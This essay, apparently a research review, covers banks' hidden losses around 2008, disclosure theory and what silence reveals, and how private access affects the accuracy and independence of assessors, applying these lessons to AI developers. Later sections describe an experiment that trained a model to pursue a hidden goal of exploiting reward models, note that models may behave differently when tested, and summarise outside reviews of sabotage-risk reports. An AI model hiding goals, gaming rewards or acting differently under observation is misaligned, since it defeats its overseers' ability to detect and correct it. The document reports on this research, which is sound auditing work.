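Bischof and colleagues also used share prices and the prices of credit default swaps to check how investors reacted when the ten American banks finally disclosed their exposure. A credit default swap is a contract that pays out if a company fails to repay its debts, so its price rises when investors think a default has become more likely.

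On average, neither share prices nor swap prices moved significantly in the three days around a bank's subprime disclosures. Swap prices jumped on other news, such as a $2 billion loss at the mortgage company Freddie Mac. But share prices fell and swap prices rose when a bank published its first formal quarterly or annual report with subprime figures, which were often higher than those it had given earlier.

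Investors had guessed a good deal about the losses before the banks disclosed them. They could see from the market for mortgage securities that the losses were large, but they could not tell which banks had incurred them, so they suspected sound banks as well as unsound ones. Bischof and colleagues note that nobody can observe how investors would have reacted to earlier disclosure, which might have caused a panic.

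### How much did the accounts leave out?

Ordinary loans were a much larger part of banks' assets than subprime securities. A bank's allowance is the money it sets aside for loans it thinks will go bad. Bischof and colleagues compared the allowances of 237 American banks at the end of 2008 with the losses the market expected. They took the market's expectations from early 2009 reports by Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P), and from the Federal Reserve's stress test of the largest banks.

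For the 15 largest banks with suitable data, the typical market estimate was three times the allowance. The banks went on to write off loans worth roughly what the market had expected. The four biggest show this well:

| Bank | Set aside by the end of 2008 | Market estimate, early 2009 | Written off, 2009–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | $23.1 billion | $83.6 billion | $89.7 billion |
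| Citigroup | $29.6 billion | $63.5 billion | $87.7 billion |
| JP Morgan | $23.2 billion | $70.8 billion | $58.9 billion |
| Wells Fargo | $21.1 billion | $62.6 billion | $47.2 billion |

Together the four banks had set aside $97 billion. Outsiders' estimates add up to about $281 billion, very close to the eventual write-offs of about $284 billion, but they were $24 billion too low for Citigroup and $15 billion too high for Wells Fargo. The close match on the total is partly luck, because the write-offs include some loans made after 2008 and government rescues affected how many borrowers defaulted.

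Across all 237 banks, the market estimates were about five times the allowances. That figure is less reliable because Bischof and colleagues had no separate forecasts for the smaller banks. They applied one expected loss rate to every bank's home loans, another to every bank's business loans, and so on, although some banks had surely lent more carefully than others.

A bank could have a low allowance without breaking the rules, because banks could set money aside only for losses that were probable and resulted from events that had already happened. Standard-setters have since replaced this rule with one based on expected losses. Even if the rule kept allowances low, banks could have warned investors in other ways, but few did. US companies must report important events promptly on a form called an 8-K. Of 911 financial institutions, only 23 used it in 2007 or 2008 to announce loan losses that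 they expected but had not yet recorded. None did so in the second half of 2008, when the losses were clearly coming.

Banks also had to state the market value of their loans in the notes to their accounts, and some of the larger ones disclosed more of their losses there. Capital One had set aside $4.5 billion, but its notes valued its loans at $10.1 billion less than its balance sheet did. Together these came to $14.6 billion, more than the market estimate of $11.8 billion. For the typical bank among the 15, the market estimate was three times the bank's own figure, but only 1.3 times once the gap in the notes was added to that figure. Readers of these notes could therefore have found much of the missing loss. The notes of most smaller banks would not have helped them, because in the full sample the losses implied by the notes had almost no relation to market estimates or to later write-offs.

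Regulators can restrict or close a bank whose capital falls too low, so admitting losses was riskiest for banks with little capital to spare. Banks in the bottom quarter for capital did set aside less for losses than other banks with similar loans and similar market estimates.

### Losses that only an inspector could find

None of these comparisons shows whether the banks knew more than they recorded. The European Central Bank (ECB) was able to check in 2014, when it reviewed the 2013 accounts of the euro area's largest banks as it took over their supervision. Reviewers examined a sample of each bank's troubled loans, extended the results to the rest of its lending, and checked the models the bank used to calculate its allowance. They applied the accounting rules already in force, so a bank could not blame the rules for any shortfall.

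Bischof and colleagues report that the review raised loan-loss provisions at 112 of the 130 banks and left the other 18 unchanged. The average increase across all 130 was €331 million, which implies a total of about €43 billion. Banca Monte dei Paschi di Siena in Italy had to add almost €4.2 billion, or 18% of its existing allowance, and Piraeus Bank in Greece had to increase its allowance by 47%. Banks with the least capital again had the largest shortfalls, although Bischof and colleagues had the data to test this for only about 75 banks.

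An outsider with only the published accounts could not have found these losses, because the evidence was in the loan files. The accounting rules left room for judgment, and the banks used it in their own favour. The review came years after the crisis and covered only European banks, so it doesn't show how much American banks had concealed in 2008.

An assessor with access to private data may still choose not to act. Gallemore (2013), in *Does bank opacity enable regulatory forbearance?*, studied about 7,000 American commercial banks, of which 258 failed between 2007 and 2010. He treated a bank as opaque if it was slow to set money aside for loans that were going bad. Opaque banks were less likely to fail, and regulators were more lenient towards them. Most were small lenders whose regulators probably knew their true condition from inspections and private data. Gallemore's explanation is that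 regulators find it easier to leave a weak bank open when depositors can't see that it is weak. They may have good reason to, because closing one bank can frighten the customers of others.

This makes hidden losses harder to study. Researchers often use bank failures to tell which banks were in trouble. If regulators tend to spare opaque banks, some of the banks with the worst hidden losses will appear in the data as survivors.

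### The warnings that were already public

Some of the danger had been visible all along. In *Were Information Intermediaries Sensitive to the Financial Statement-based Leading Indicators*, Desai, Rajgopal and Yu used the detailed quarterly reports that American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, file with the Federal Reserve. They searched about 350 companies' reports for the end of 2006 for features associated with failure between 2008 and 2010.

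The 30 companies that later failed differed from the whole sample in four ways, all shown by figures that were public by February 2007. Construction and commercial property loans made up 69% of their lending, compared with 48% in the whole sample. Promises to fund more property development, which do not count as loans until the borrower draws the money, came to 12% of their assets, compared with 6%. Deposits of $100,000 or more, whose owners often lacked insurance and could withdraw them quickly, came to 24% of assets, compared with 16%. Loans on which borrowers had fallen behind made up 0.81% of lending, compared with 0.65%.

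The comparison makes the filings look somewhat more useful than they were at the time. Desai and colleagues knew that property had caused the crisis when they chose which features to test, while an analyst in early 2007 had to work out that property was where to look. The researchers also don't report how many healthy banks looked just as risky, so it isn't clear how many false alarms a careful reader would have raised.

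The two kinds of miss also happened at different kinds of bank. Lehman and Merrill, whose subprime holdings outsiders could not see, were investment banks and filed no such reports with the Federal Reserve. Even banks that did file were not asked for their subprime holdings. The typical failed company in Desai and colleagues' sample was a lender with about $2 billion of assets that had lent too much to property developers and had reported those loans.

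### Four kinds of outsider compared

Desai and colleagues then asked which outsiders had responded to the warnings, comparing stock analysts, the rating agency S&P, auditors and short sellers. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back later at a lower price, so they profit when a company does badly.

Desai and colleagues used a different measure for each group of outsiders. For short sellers they started with short interest, the percentage of a company's shares that short sellers have sold in this way. They adjusted it for features that normally attract or deter short selling, such as a company's size and how often its shares change hands, and called the remainder abnormal short interest. For analysts they used the average recommendation, and for S&P its credit rating. Auditors rarely comment in public on a client's prospects, so the researchers used audit fees, reasoning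 that auditors charge more for a riskier client. They took all these measures around March, after the year-end reports had come out.

| | March 2005 | March 2006 | March 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal short interest, all banks | 0.66% | 1.08% | 2.40% | 4.48% |
| Abnormal short interest, banks that later failed | 0.95% | 1.81% | 3.68% | 7.34% |
| Average analyst recommendation (1 = strong buy, 5 = sell) | 2.63 | 2.60 | 2.68 | 2.69 |
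| Average S&P rating (lower = safer) | 7.28 | 7.03 | 6.98 | 6.78 |

Short sellers nearly quadrupled their abnormal positions in the two years to March 2007. Analysts' recommendations stayed between "buy" and "hold" throughout, and S&P's average rating improved slightly. Average audit fees rose only from $1.77 million to $1.88 million over three years. Auditors gave no bank in the sample a formal warning about its survival in 2006 or 2007.

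The short sellers also acted before credit specialists did. Their positions grew steadily through the second half of 2006. The main index of subprime securities stayed flat until late January 2007, and swap prices for the eight banks that had them stayed flat until June.

Short sellers probably did not have secret information. Short interest in March 2007 predicted later bank failures when Desai and colleagues used it alone, but it added no significant predictive power once they included features from the banks' own filings. Beyond what ordinary bank characteristics explained, the filings accounted for about 2 percentage points of the variation in short interest between banks in early 2005 and 14 points in early 2007. Desai and colleagues can't show that short sellers read the filings, since investors worried about house prices would have picked many of the same banks.

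Analysts did slightly better than the averages suggest. In March 2007 they gave weaker recommendations to banks with more overdue loans, and banks' filings explained 11 percentage points of the variation in recommendations, up from 6 in 2005. So analysts had some idea which banks were worse than others, but they did not conclude that banks in general had become a bad investment. Conflicts of interest don't seem to explain this, because analysts whose employers had managed a bank's share sales were no more favourable than the rest.

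To test who moved first, Desai and colleagues followed each bank from quarter to quarter and estimated two equations together:

short interest now = a × short interest last quarter + b × recommendation last quarter

recommendation now = c × short interest last quarter + d × recommendation last quarter

Each equation also allows for fixed differences between banks. If short sellers moved first, c should differ from zero and b should not. The estimate of c was 0.11 and statistically significant, while the estimate of b was not significant. When short interest rose by one percentage point, the average recommendation was 0.11 points weaker on the five-point scale in the next quarter. Analysts may have reacted more slowly to the same news rather than copied short sellers.

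The test provides much less evidence about ratings. Neither short interest nor ratings predicted the other, and there was only weak evidence that ratings followed analysts' recommendations. Only 59 banks in the sample had an S&P rating. The averages and spreads for the failed banks suggest that only two of them were rated, so the study can hardly show how S&P judged banks that were about to fail. Ratings may also have stayed high because S&P expected governments to rescue large banks.

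Short sellers' record also deserves some scepticism. Short selling was growing across the whole stock market, from 2.9% of shares at other companies in March 2005 to 5.3% in March 2008, so part of the rise at banks was not specific to them. Abnormal short interest also varied greatly among the banks that failed, so a few heavily shorted banks pulled up the average while short sellers largely overlooked others. Most of the banks they bet against survived.

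Still, a short seller could sometimes detect an opaque bank's hidden losses. In April 2008 David Einhorn, a hedge fund manager who had bet against Lehman, argued at an investment conference that Lehman "could have taken many billions more in write-down than it did". He relied on market prices and Lehman's published figures. His warning turned out to be right, but others had a reason to discount it because he stood to make money if they believed him.

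### How slowly did forecasts catch up?

Desai and colleagues studied recommendations, while *Bank earnings forecasts, risk and the crisis* (2014) covers 36,343 earnings forecasts for 411 European banks between 2003 and 2009. During the crisis, errors were larger for banks with more credit risk and more risk of running out of cash or becoming insolvent, whether analysts were optimistic or pessimistic. Before the crisis, these risks did not have the expected effect on accuracy.

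An earlier chapter on the same forecasts, *Bank Risk and Analysts' Forecasts* (2011), concludes that the higher risk was "neither immediately expected nor quickly built into analyst forecasts". It attributes this to accounting data that reflected risk poorly and late, and rejects the explanation that analysts as a group are bad at judging risk. This differs from the American explanation, but both could be right. The Federal Reserve's reports are standardised and detailed, while European supervisors who reviewed banks' 2007 reports complained that they contained too little about mortgage securities and how banks managed their risks.

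These two studies report how big the errors were but not whether revisions predicted them, so they don't prove underreaction. A recession that nobody expected would also produce big errors. The ECB's *Assessing the accuracy of euro area bank analysts' earnings forecasts* (2017) found that analysts overestimated the profitability of 27 euro area banks on average between 2007 and 2015, most of all during recessions. The ECB thinks this may simply reflect shocks that came after the forecasts. Fines, which are hard to predict, added to the errors.

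Analysts' accuracy before a crisis can also be misleading. Beccalli, Bozzolan and colleagues (2013), in *Earnings management, forecast guidance and the banking crisis*, found that 68% of the results of 55 European banks matched or beat analysts' consensus forecast before the crisis, but only 28% did during it. They also found signs that banks adjusted their reported earnings before the crisis but not during it. Some of the earlier successes may therefore reflect how managers prepared the accounts more than how well analysts understood the banks.

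Vyas (2011), in *The Timeliness of Accounting Write‐Downs by U.S. Financial Institutions*, comes closest to testing whether late disclosure itself slowed outsiders down. He compared when American institutions wrote down their risky assets with when market indices for the same kinds of asset fell. The write-downs came later than the falls in the indices, especially at institutions that had more debt, were closer to their regulatory limits or held more complicated assets. Institutions whose managers faced investigations or lawsuits wrote their assets down sooner than others.

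Share prices reflected an institution's risky holdings sooner when its write-downs were more timely. Outsiders therefore took longer to learn about institutions that delayed admitting losses, even though the market indices were available to everyone. An index shows how far a type of security has fallen, but not how much of it a particular bank owns. Vyas accounted for many differences between the assets themselves, but institutions that delay write-downs may also be harder to understand in other ways, so the delay may not be the whole cause.

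Some researchers instead use analysts' mistakes to measure opacity. Fosu, Ntim and colleagues (2017), in *Bank opacity and risk-taking*, did this for American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2013, and found a higher risk of insolvency at banks where analysts' forecasts were less accurate or further apart. They argue that opacity encourages banks to take risks because outsiders can't see those risks and punish the banks for them. But like Zhang's measures of uncertainty, a measure built from forecast errors can't easily separate a secretive bank from an erratic one, though Fosu and colleagues tried to allow for this.

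### Silicon Valley Bank

The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 is an unusually clear case of a loss that outsiders could see. The Californian bank, which served technology start-ups, had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds while interest rates were low, and the bonds lost value when rates rose in 2022. Most of the fall did not reduce the bank's reported capital, because accounting rules let a bank record bonds at cost if it intends to hold them until they are repaid. But the parent company's annual report, published two weeks before the failure, listed the bonds' market value next to their cost. The gap was nearly as large as the company's entire equity, the amount that would be left for shareholders after it paid its debts.

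Most analysts who followed the company still recommended buying or holding its shares. Moody's, a rating agency, did not lower the company's rating until 8 March, two days before regulators closed the bank. Even then, it kept the rating at investment grade, the range for borrowers it considers fairly safe.

The analysts probably misjudged the depositors. A bank gets its money back in full on bonds it holds to maturity, so an analyst who expected customers to stay had a reason to ignore the loss. But Bischof and colleagues had pointed out in 2020 that a bank may have to sell its bonds at the market price if its customers can withdraw their money at any time, so its funding matters more than its managers' plans. Silicon Valley Bank's filings also showed that most of its deposits were above the insured limit. Heavy reliance on large deposits was one of the features that Desai and colleagues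 had found in the banks that failed after 2007.

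## Why do outsiders not treat silence as bad news?

Most of the large banks that held subprime securities gave no figures for them until September 2007 or later. An outsider could have reasoned that a bank with no such holdings would gain by saying so, and that a silent bank therefore probably had some. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that under certain conditions this reasoning pushes every company to publish everything it knows, a result called unraveling. If this held in practice, companies could not hide losses by staying silent, and disclosure laws would be unnecessary.

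### How unraveling works

Suppose five lenders have bad loans of $0, $10 million, $20 million, $30 million and $40 million. Investors know these five amounts but not which lender has which. While all five stay silent, investors assume that each has the average, $20 million. The lender with no bad loans does better by publishing its accounts, so it publishes. The average among the other four is now $25 million, which gives the lender with $10 million even more reason to publish. Once it does, the average among the last three is $30 million, so the lender with $20 million publishes, and then the lender with $30 million. Only the lender with $40 million gains nothing by publishing, and investors can work out the amount of its bad loans from its silence.

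*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) shows that a seller with no competitors faces the same pressure. In its example, a monopolist sells apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100. The law forbids him to lie, but he may say as little as he likes. If the label promises "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the box has no label, the buyer concludes that it is empty. The seller therefore does best by printing the true number.

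Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a more general version, in which a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. The salesman could always reveal everything and lead the buyer to the truth, so he will conceal data only if the buyer's estimate ends up at least as high. The estimate is therefore never too low. But a buyer who reasons correctly is right on average, so the estimate can't ever be too high either, and the salesman can't gain by concealing anything. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

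### What the argument needs

Disclosures have to be true, and outsiders have to be able to check them. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A buyer should treat a claim that nobody can check as if the seller had said nothing. By this standard, Deutsche Bank's claim to be "not exposed" to subprime told investors very little. Grossman thought warranties could sometimes take the place of claims that buyers can't check. A carmaker can't easily prove that it builds its cars well, but it can promise to pay if they break down, and buyers can be suspicious of a carmaker that won't.

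Unraveling also requires disclosure to be cheap. Suppose companies' values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and publishing costs a company 10, perhaps because competitors would learn from what it published. A company worth 20 then nets 10 by publishing. If every company worth less than 20 stays silent, investors will pay 10, the group's average value, for a silent company. The company worth 20 is therefore indifferent between publishing and silence, and those worth less prefer silence. Unraveling stops at 20, and would stop at 50 if publishing cost 25.

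Outsiders must also know that the company has the information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news that would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings, such as their own earnings forecasts. One of his answers is that investors can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news. Libgober, Michaeli and Wiedman (2023), in *With a Grain of Salt*, restate the price that investors should pay for a silent company:

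price after silence = P(informed, given silence) × average value of companies that hide + P(uninformed, given silence) × average value of all companies

Suppose half of the companies know their own value and half don't. The price after silence settles at about 41. Out of 100 companies, 50 don't know their value and are worth 50 on average. About 21 others know they are worth less than 41 and hide it, and they are worth about 21 on average. The average for all 71 silent companies is 41, so investors are paying the right price. If 90% of companies know their value, the price falls to 24, and if 99% do, it falls to 9.

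Finally, outsiders have to infer that silence is bad news, which takes effort, and people have limited time. In *Disclosure to a Credulous Audience*, Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh (2004) model observers who divide their attention between what some companies have disclosed and what it means that others have not. In the model, companies disclose only some of what they know, and observers are too optimistic. In *Limited Attention, Information Disclosure, and Financial Reporting*, Hirshleifer and Teoh (2002) argue that how companies present their accounts can affect share prices when investors are only partly attentive. The loan losses that some large banks revealed only in the notes to their accounts may be an example.

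Suppose half of investors ignore silence and value a silent company at 50, the other half reason correctly, and the price is the average of the two valuations. Every company worth less than 33 then stays silent, because the attentive investors value a silent company at 17, which makes its price 33.

| What stops the unraveling | Companies that stay silent | Price of a silent company | Its true average value |
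|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Only the worst | 0 | 0 |
| Publishing costs 10 | Those worth less than 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Half of companies don't know their value | Those that don't know, and those that know it is below 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Half of investors ignore silence | Those worth less than 33 | 33 | 17 |

Companies keep quiet in three of these cases, but investors overpay only when some investors ignore the silence. Widespread secrecy alone therefore does not show that outsiders are too trusting. Researchers also have to compare what outsiders believed about silent companies with what those companies were like.

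Silence should also change how much outsiders trust other sources. Libgober and colleagues consider a rumour that is either exactly right or pure noise. In one of their examples, the rumour has a 40% chance of being right, 60% of companies know their own value, and those that do will publish any value above 40. By their formulas, a company's silence raises the chance that an unfavourable rumour is right to 51% and cuts the chance for a favourable one to 29%, because a company that knew of such good news would have published it. They also find that companies withhold more when they expect an outside source to report on them later. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) uses a different model and finds that public information can lead companies to disclose more, so the theory does not settle whether outside scrutiny makes companies more open.

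### How much should silence change an estimate?

Take 100 AI developers, of which 20 are hiding a serious problem. Suppose that developers with a problem publish their test results 10% of the time and the others 70% of the time. Two of the 20 troubled developers will publish and 18 will stay silent. Of the 80 sound ones, 56 will publish and 24 will stay silent. So 42 developers are silent, and 18 of them have a problem:

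P(problem, given silence) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 = 43%

A reader who ignores silence still puts the chance that a developer is unsound at 20%. Even a reader who interprets silence correctly should think a silent developer is more likely to be sound than not. Extreme skepticism would be a mistake, because nearly a third of sound developers also publish nothing.

The answer depends heavily on how often sound developers publish. If they publish as rarely as the troubled ones, silence carries no information.

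| Sound developers that publish | Chance that a silent developer has a problem |
|---|---|
| 10% | 20% |
| 30% | 24% |
| 70% | 43% |
| 95% | 82% |

Ignoring silence causes the largest error when the reader also takes good news seriously. Only two of the 58 developers that publish have a problem, so the reader is right to lower each one's estimated chance of a problem to about 3%. But if the reader leaves the 42 silent developers at 20%, the estimates add up to about 10 developers with problems out of 100, half the true number. Each judgment looks reasonable on its own, because the reader changed estimates only where evidence arrived.

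### Do people draw the inference in experiments?

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a two-player game. The sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and either reports it truthfully or leaves the report blank. The receiver then guesses the number and earns more for a closer guess, while the sender earns more for a higher one. Reporting is free, and the receiver knows that the sender has seen the number. If unraveling fails, the likely reason is that receivers don't infer a low number from a blank report, or that senders expect them not to.

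Senders reported high numbers and withheld low ones, and many receivers were not skeptical enough about blank reports. For example, if senders hid only 1s and 2s, the best guess after a blank report would be 1.5, but a receiver who ignored the blank would guess 3, the average of all five numbers.

Jin and colleagues also asked both players what they expected. Senders who expected receivers to guess higher when a number was hidden withheld more, and their expectations were accurate on average. They withheld numbers because they correctly predicted that receivers would guess too high. Receivers' guesses matched their own stated beliefs, so the high guesses came from a mistaken belief about the hidden numbers rather than from carelessness in choosing a guess.

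Receivers were not skeptical enough when they did not learn the true number after each round. AI assessors are more like these receivers than stock analysts are, because they may never learn whether a developer was hiding a problem. However, professional evaluators have thought harder about developers' motives than laboratory volunteers have about a stranger's, and the experiment can't show how much that helps.

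### Films that critics could not see

Film studios normally show a new film to critics before its release. Sometimes they don't, a practice called cold opening, and the usual reason is presumably that they expect bad reviews. A filmgoer who sees no reviews on opening day should therefore conclude that the film is probably bad.

Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, studied 1,303 films that opened widely in the United States, some of them "cold", meaning that critics had not seen them in advance. They measured quality by critics' ratings, which came out a few days late for cold openings. Among films of similar quality, and allowing for factors such as budget, advertising and genre, cold openings earned 10% to 30% more at the box office. Audiences seemed disappointed, as fans rated cold-opened films about half a point lower on a ten-point scale than films of similar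 quality that critics had seen in advance.

*Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2013), a follow-up paper, explains these results by how many steps of reasoning people take. If quality runs evenly from 0 to 100, a filmgoer who never asks why there are no reviews expects 50. One who realises that studios hide the worse half expects 25, and one who realises that studios know this expects less again. Full unraveling requires everyone to carry this reasoning to the end. A model in which many filmgoers stop early fits the data better than one in which nobody does.

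Studios seem to have noticed the advantage of cold opening. They opened 6% of the films in the sample cold between 2000 and 2005, and 18% between 2006 and 2009. The advantage was smaller in Mexico, where films usually arrived after the American reviews. This is what we would expect if the extra revenue came from people who did not yet know how bad the film was.

But studios choose which films to open cold, and they never chose a very good one, so the comparison can't show what the practice would do for an average film. The extra revenue was statistically significant only in the later years. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo considered whether studios used cold openings for awful films with brilliant trailers. If so, heavy advertising should have gone with higher revenue for these films, but it went with lower revenue. Other hidden differences are harder to rule out. Many filmgoers probably never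 noticed that the reviews were missing, which is different from noticing and drawing no conclusion.

Investors have more money at stake, but they may make the same mistake. *The Dog that Did Not Bark* examines companies that give no earnings guidance, the forecasts managers publish about their own results. Its possible explanations for why share prices don't fully reflect this silence include investors' limited attention and their failure to think through why a company would keep quiet. However, investors did suspect silent banks in 2007, once mortgage securities had lost value. People may draw the right conclusion from silence when something prompts them to ask about it, but miss it in ordinary times.

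### When is "unknown" the right entry?

An assessor who can't find a developer's result on a safety test will often record it as "unknown", which is accurate. But leaving the item out when averaging the developer's results is a mistake, because it assumes that the hidden result is about as good as the published ones. Scoring the item as zero, as a transparency index might, is a fair way to measure openness, but it is a correct estimate of risk only if all the conditions for unraveling hold.

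Assessors also have no reason to change their estimate when the silence has nothing to do with the result. If a security rule prevents every developer from publishing details of a test for cyberattack skills, sound and unsound developers will be equally silent, and the 20% from the earlier calculation stays at 20%. Silence is weak evidence when a test is new and few developers have run it. It is much stronger evidence of a bad result when most competitors publish theirs, or when the developer used to publish its own and has stopped, since that developer has already shown that it can run the test and publish the result.

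Readers should be just as careful with selective publication. Milgrom considered a buyer who has time for only a few of a salesman's many pieces of data. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, so the buyer should assume that each of the others is no better than the worst one shown. Suppose a developer runs ten comparable safety tests and publishes three, with scores of 95, 90 and 80 out of 100. The reader should assume that the other seven scored 80 or below. An assessor who applies the published average of 88 to all ten tests is treating the developer's selection as a fair sample.

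Assessors rarely know the publication rates needed for the calculation, and the table above shows how much those rates matter. They could give a range and list the assumed rates beside it. An assessor can often narrow the range by asking the developer whether it ran the test. A developer that has no result can say so, which distinguishes it from one that has a result but won't release it. In Dye's model, this would be like raising the share of companies that know their value from half to nearly all, and the right price for a silent company would fall from 41 towards zero. The developer could still refuse to answer or give a false answer, but a false answer is riskier than silence because staff or documents may later contradict it. The same reasoning applies to outside evaluators, since one that leaves an assessment without publishing anything may have found a problem or may have run out of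 time.

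## Does private access make an assessor more accurate or less independent?

An assessor who can't tell what a company's silence means can ask for private access. Evaluators who work inside an AI developer see unpublished evidence, which could make them more accurate. But the developer decides whom to admit, and an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to judge it leniently. Research on stock analysts has found signs of both effects.

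### Analysts who got closer

The analysts whom Brown and colleagues surveyed valued private phone calls with managers more than any other direct contact. For *Private Interaction Between Firm Management and Sell-Side Analysts* (2014), Eugene Soltes got rare access to a large New York-listed company's own records of its private contacts with analysts. He concluded that the contacts mattered to analysts mainly for reasons other than news that would help them forecast the company's earnings. But he studied only one company, and a company that keeps careful records and shares them with a professor is probably not leaking its results to favoured analysts.

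Broader samples do link access to accuracy. Green, Jame and colleagues studied the conferences where brokers introduce company executives to investors in *Access to Management and the Informativeness of Analyst Research* (2014). The host broker's analysts made more accurate and more timely forecasts for attending companies than analysts at other brokers did. Share prices also moved more when the host's analysts changed their recommendations, especially in the days after the conference.

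*Seeing Is Believing* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2016) examined visits to companies' premises in China, using disclosures by companies on the Shenzhen stock exchange. Analysts who made a visit improved their forecasts more than analysts who didn't. This comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of access, because brokers may invite companies that their analysts already know well, and an analyst who travels to a factory is probably working harder on that company anyway. But the gain was larger at manufacturers and companies with many physical assets, where there is more to see on a tour. That suggests the visits themselves helped, since extra effort should help with any company.

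### How managers reward friendly analysts

*Evidence of Management Discrimination Among Analysts during Earnings Conference Calls* (Mayew, 2008) found that analysts with more favourable recommendations were more likely to get to ask a question on calls that anyone can listen to.

Private calls leave no transcript, so *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations* (Chen and Matsumoto, 2006) used accuracy as a sign of access. If managers tell more to analysts who recommend their company's shares, those analysts should become more accurate about the company relative to their rivals. They did, but only until 2000, when the SEC's Regulation Fair Disclosure stopped companies from giving important news to chosen analysts first. Analysts' enthusiasm for a company would presumably have survived the rule, so the timing suggests that private information explains the added accuracy.

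Ke and Yu (2006), in *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management and Survival*, studied forecasts made before the same rule took effect. Some analysts forecast too high early in the year, when managers like optimism, and too low just before the results, so that managers could announce they had beaten expectations. These analysts were more accurate than others and less likely to lose their jobs. The link was stronger when executives were selling many of their own shares and when earnings were hard to predict, the conditions in which managers' goodwill should be most valuable. Ke and Yu also inferred access from accuracy and did not observe it directly.

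The pattern held whether or not the analyst's employer did investment banking, which can create its own conflict of interest. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) found that newly listed shares did worse after a "buy" from the bank that had managed the sale than after one from an unconnected broker. But Ke and Yu's result implies that wanting access can bias an analyst's work even when no money is involved. That matters for METR, which takes no money from AI developers but needs a developer's permission to see inside it.

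An assessor can gain from access and be tilted by it at the same time, and the net effect depends on the sizes:

average squared error = spread² + tilt²

Spread is how widely an analyst's forecast errors vary, and tilt is how far the forecasts are too high or too low on average. Suppose an analyst without access has a spread of $1 a share and no tilt, so her average squared error is 1. A rival with access has a spread of $0.50 but raises his forecasts by $0.40 to please managers. His average squared error is 0.50² + 0.40², or 0.41, so his clients are better off. They would be worse off only if his tilt exceeded about $0.87.

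Clients who know an analyst's bias can do even better by subtracting it, and they can estimate it from his past forecasts. Nobody can do this for an AI evaluator yet, because evaluators have published few judgments, and later events have confirmed or refuted hardly any of them.

### An experiment that varied access

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested directly whether access helps people find something wrong with a model. Working at Anthropic, they first gave a language model a secret goal, which was to please reward models regardless of what users wanted. A reward model is a second program, often used in training, that scores answers according to what people seem to like. The researchers wrote invented documents describing 52 quirks of reward models, such as a fondness for chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong. They trained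 the language model on these documents and then trained it to exploit most of the quirks. It also exploited the others, so it had learned the general goal.

Four teams had three days to look for anything worrying in a model, without knowing that it had a hidden objective. Three teams had the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and all three found the objective. They searched the training data, used misleading prompts to expose the objective, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into pieces that a person can interpret. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, as a customer can, and did not find the objective.

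This is thin evidence because there were only four teams. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, that team would have been the restricted one a quarter of the time. The three successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the result can't show which mattered more. The researchers had also put the secret into the model through documents, which made the training data an unusually good place to look. A real developer might not know where a bad tendency came from. Anthropic later gave AI agents the same task, and they sometimes solved it, more often when the findings of many attempts were combined.

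Still, the result fits what evaluators report from real assessments. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model just before release misses weaknesses in the developer's procedures and dangers that arise while the developer is using the model internally. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

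### What METR's reviews changed

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the longest series of judgments by an outside assessor with private access to one developer. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a critical review by its internal stress-testing team, and samples of test data, and let METR interview key staff. METR also asked how Anthropic had checked that its monitors were accurate, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

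They agreed that the risk was very low, but had reservations about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks, since a model might act on bad instincts without spelling them out. They also assessed Anthropic's redactions, which were small and marked in the public version. They thought the reasons for them were good and said only two sets of redacted details, about the computing power behind Opus 4 and its differences from Opus 4.1, mattered to their conclusions.

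An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 and 9. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems in between, although some on the final list were new. A reviewer without private access could not have done this work, which improves a developer's document before anyone relies on it. As a result, though, the public reads a review of a corrected document. Similarly, a stock analyst who privately talks a finance chief out of publishing a misleading figure helps investors, but they never learn that the finance chief planned to publish it.

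In 2026, METR instead published two versions of its March review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, with an appendix on how they differed. In May it also published an original and an updated review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI automating research, and told readers to refer to the original review.

That original review found Anthropic's conclusion inadequately supported. Anthropic had relied on a survey of staff about how they used the model. METR objected that the survey was small, that its questions were coarse and badly framed, and that METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get reliable answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it automated the whole job.

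METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, but that since the model's release, METR's own tests had shown what the model could not do, and nobody had reported the model automating a key field of research. So METR based its conclusion on its own testing and on evidence from public use, and private access mainly showed how weak Anthropic's case was.

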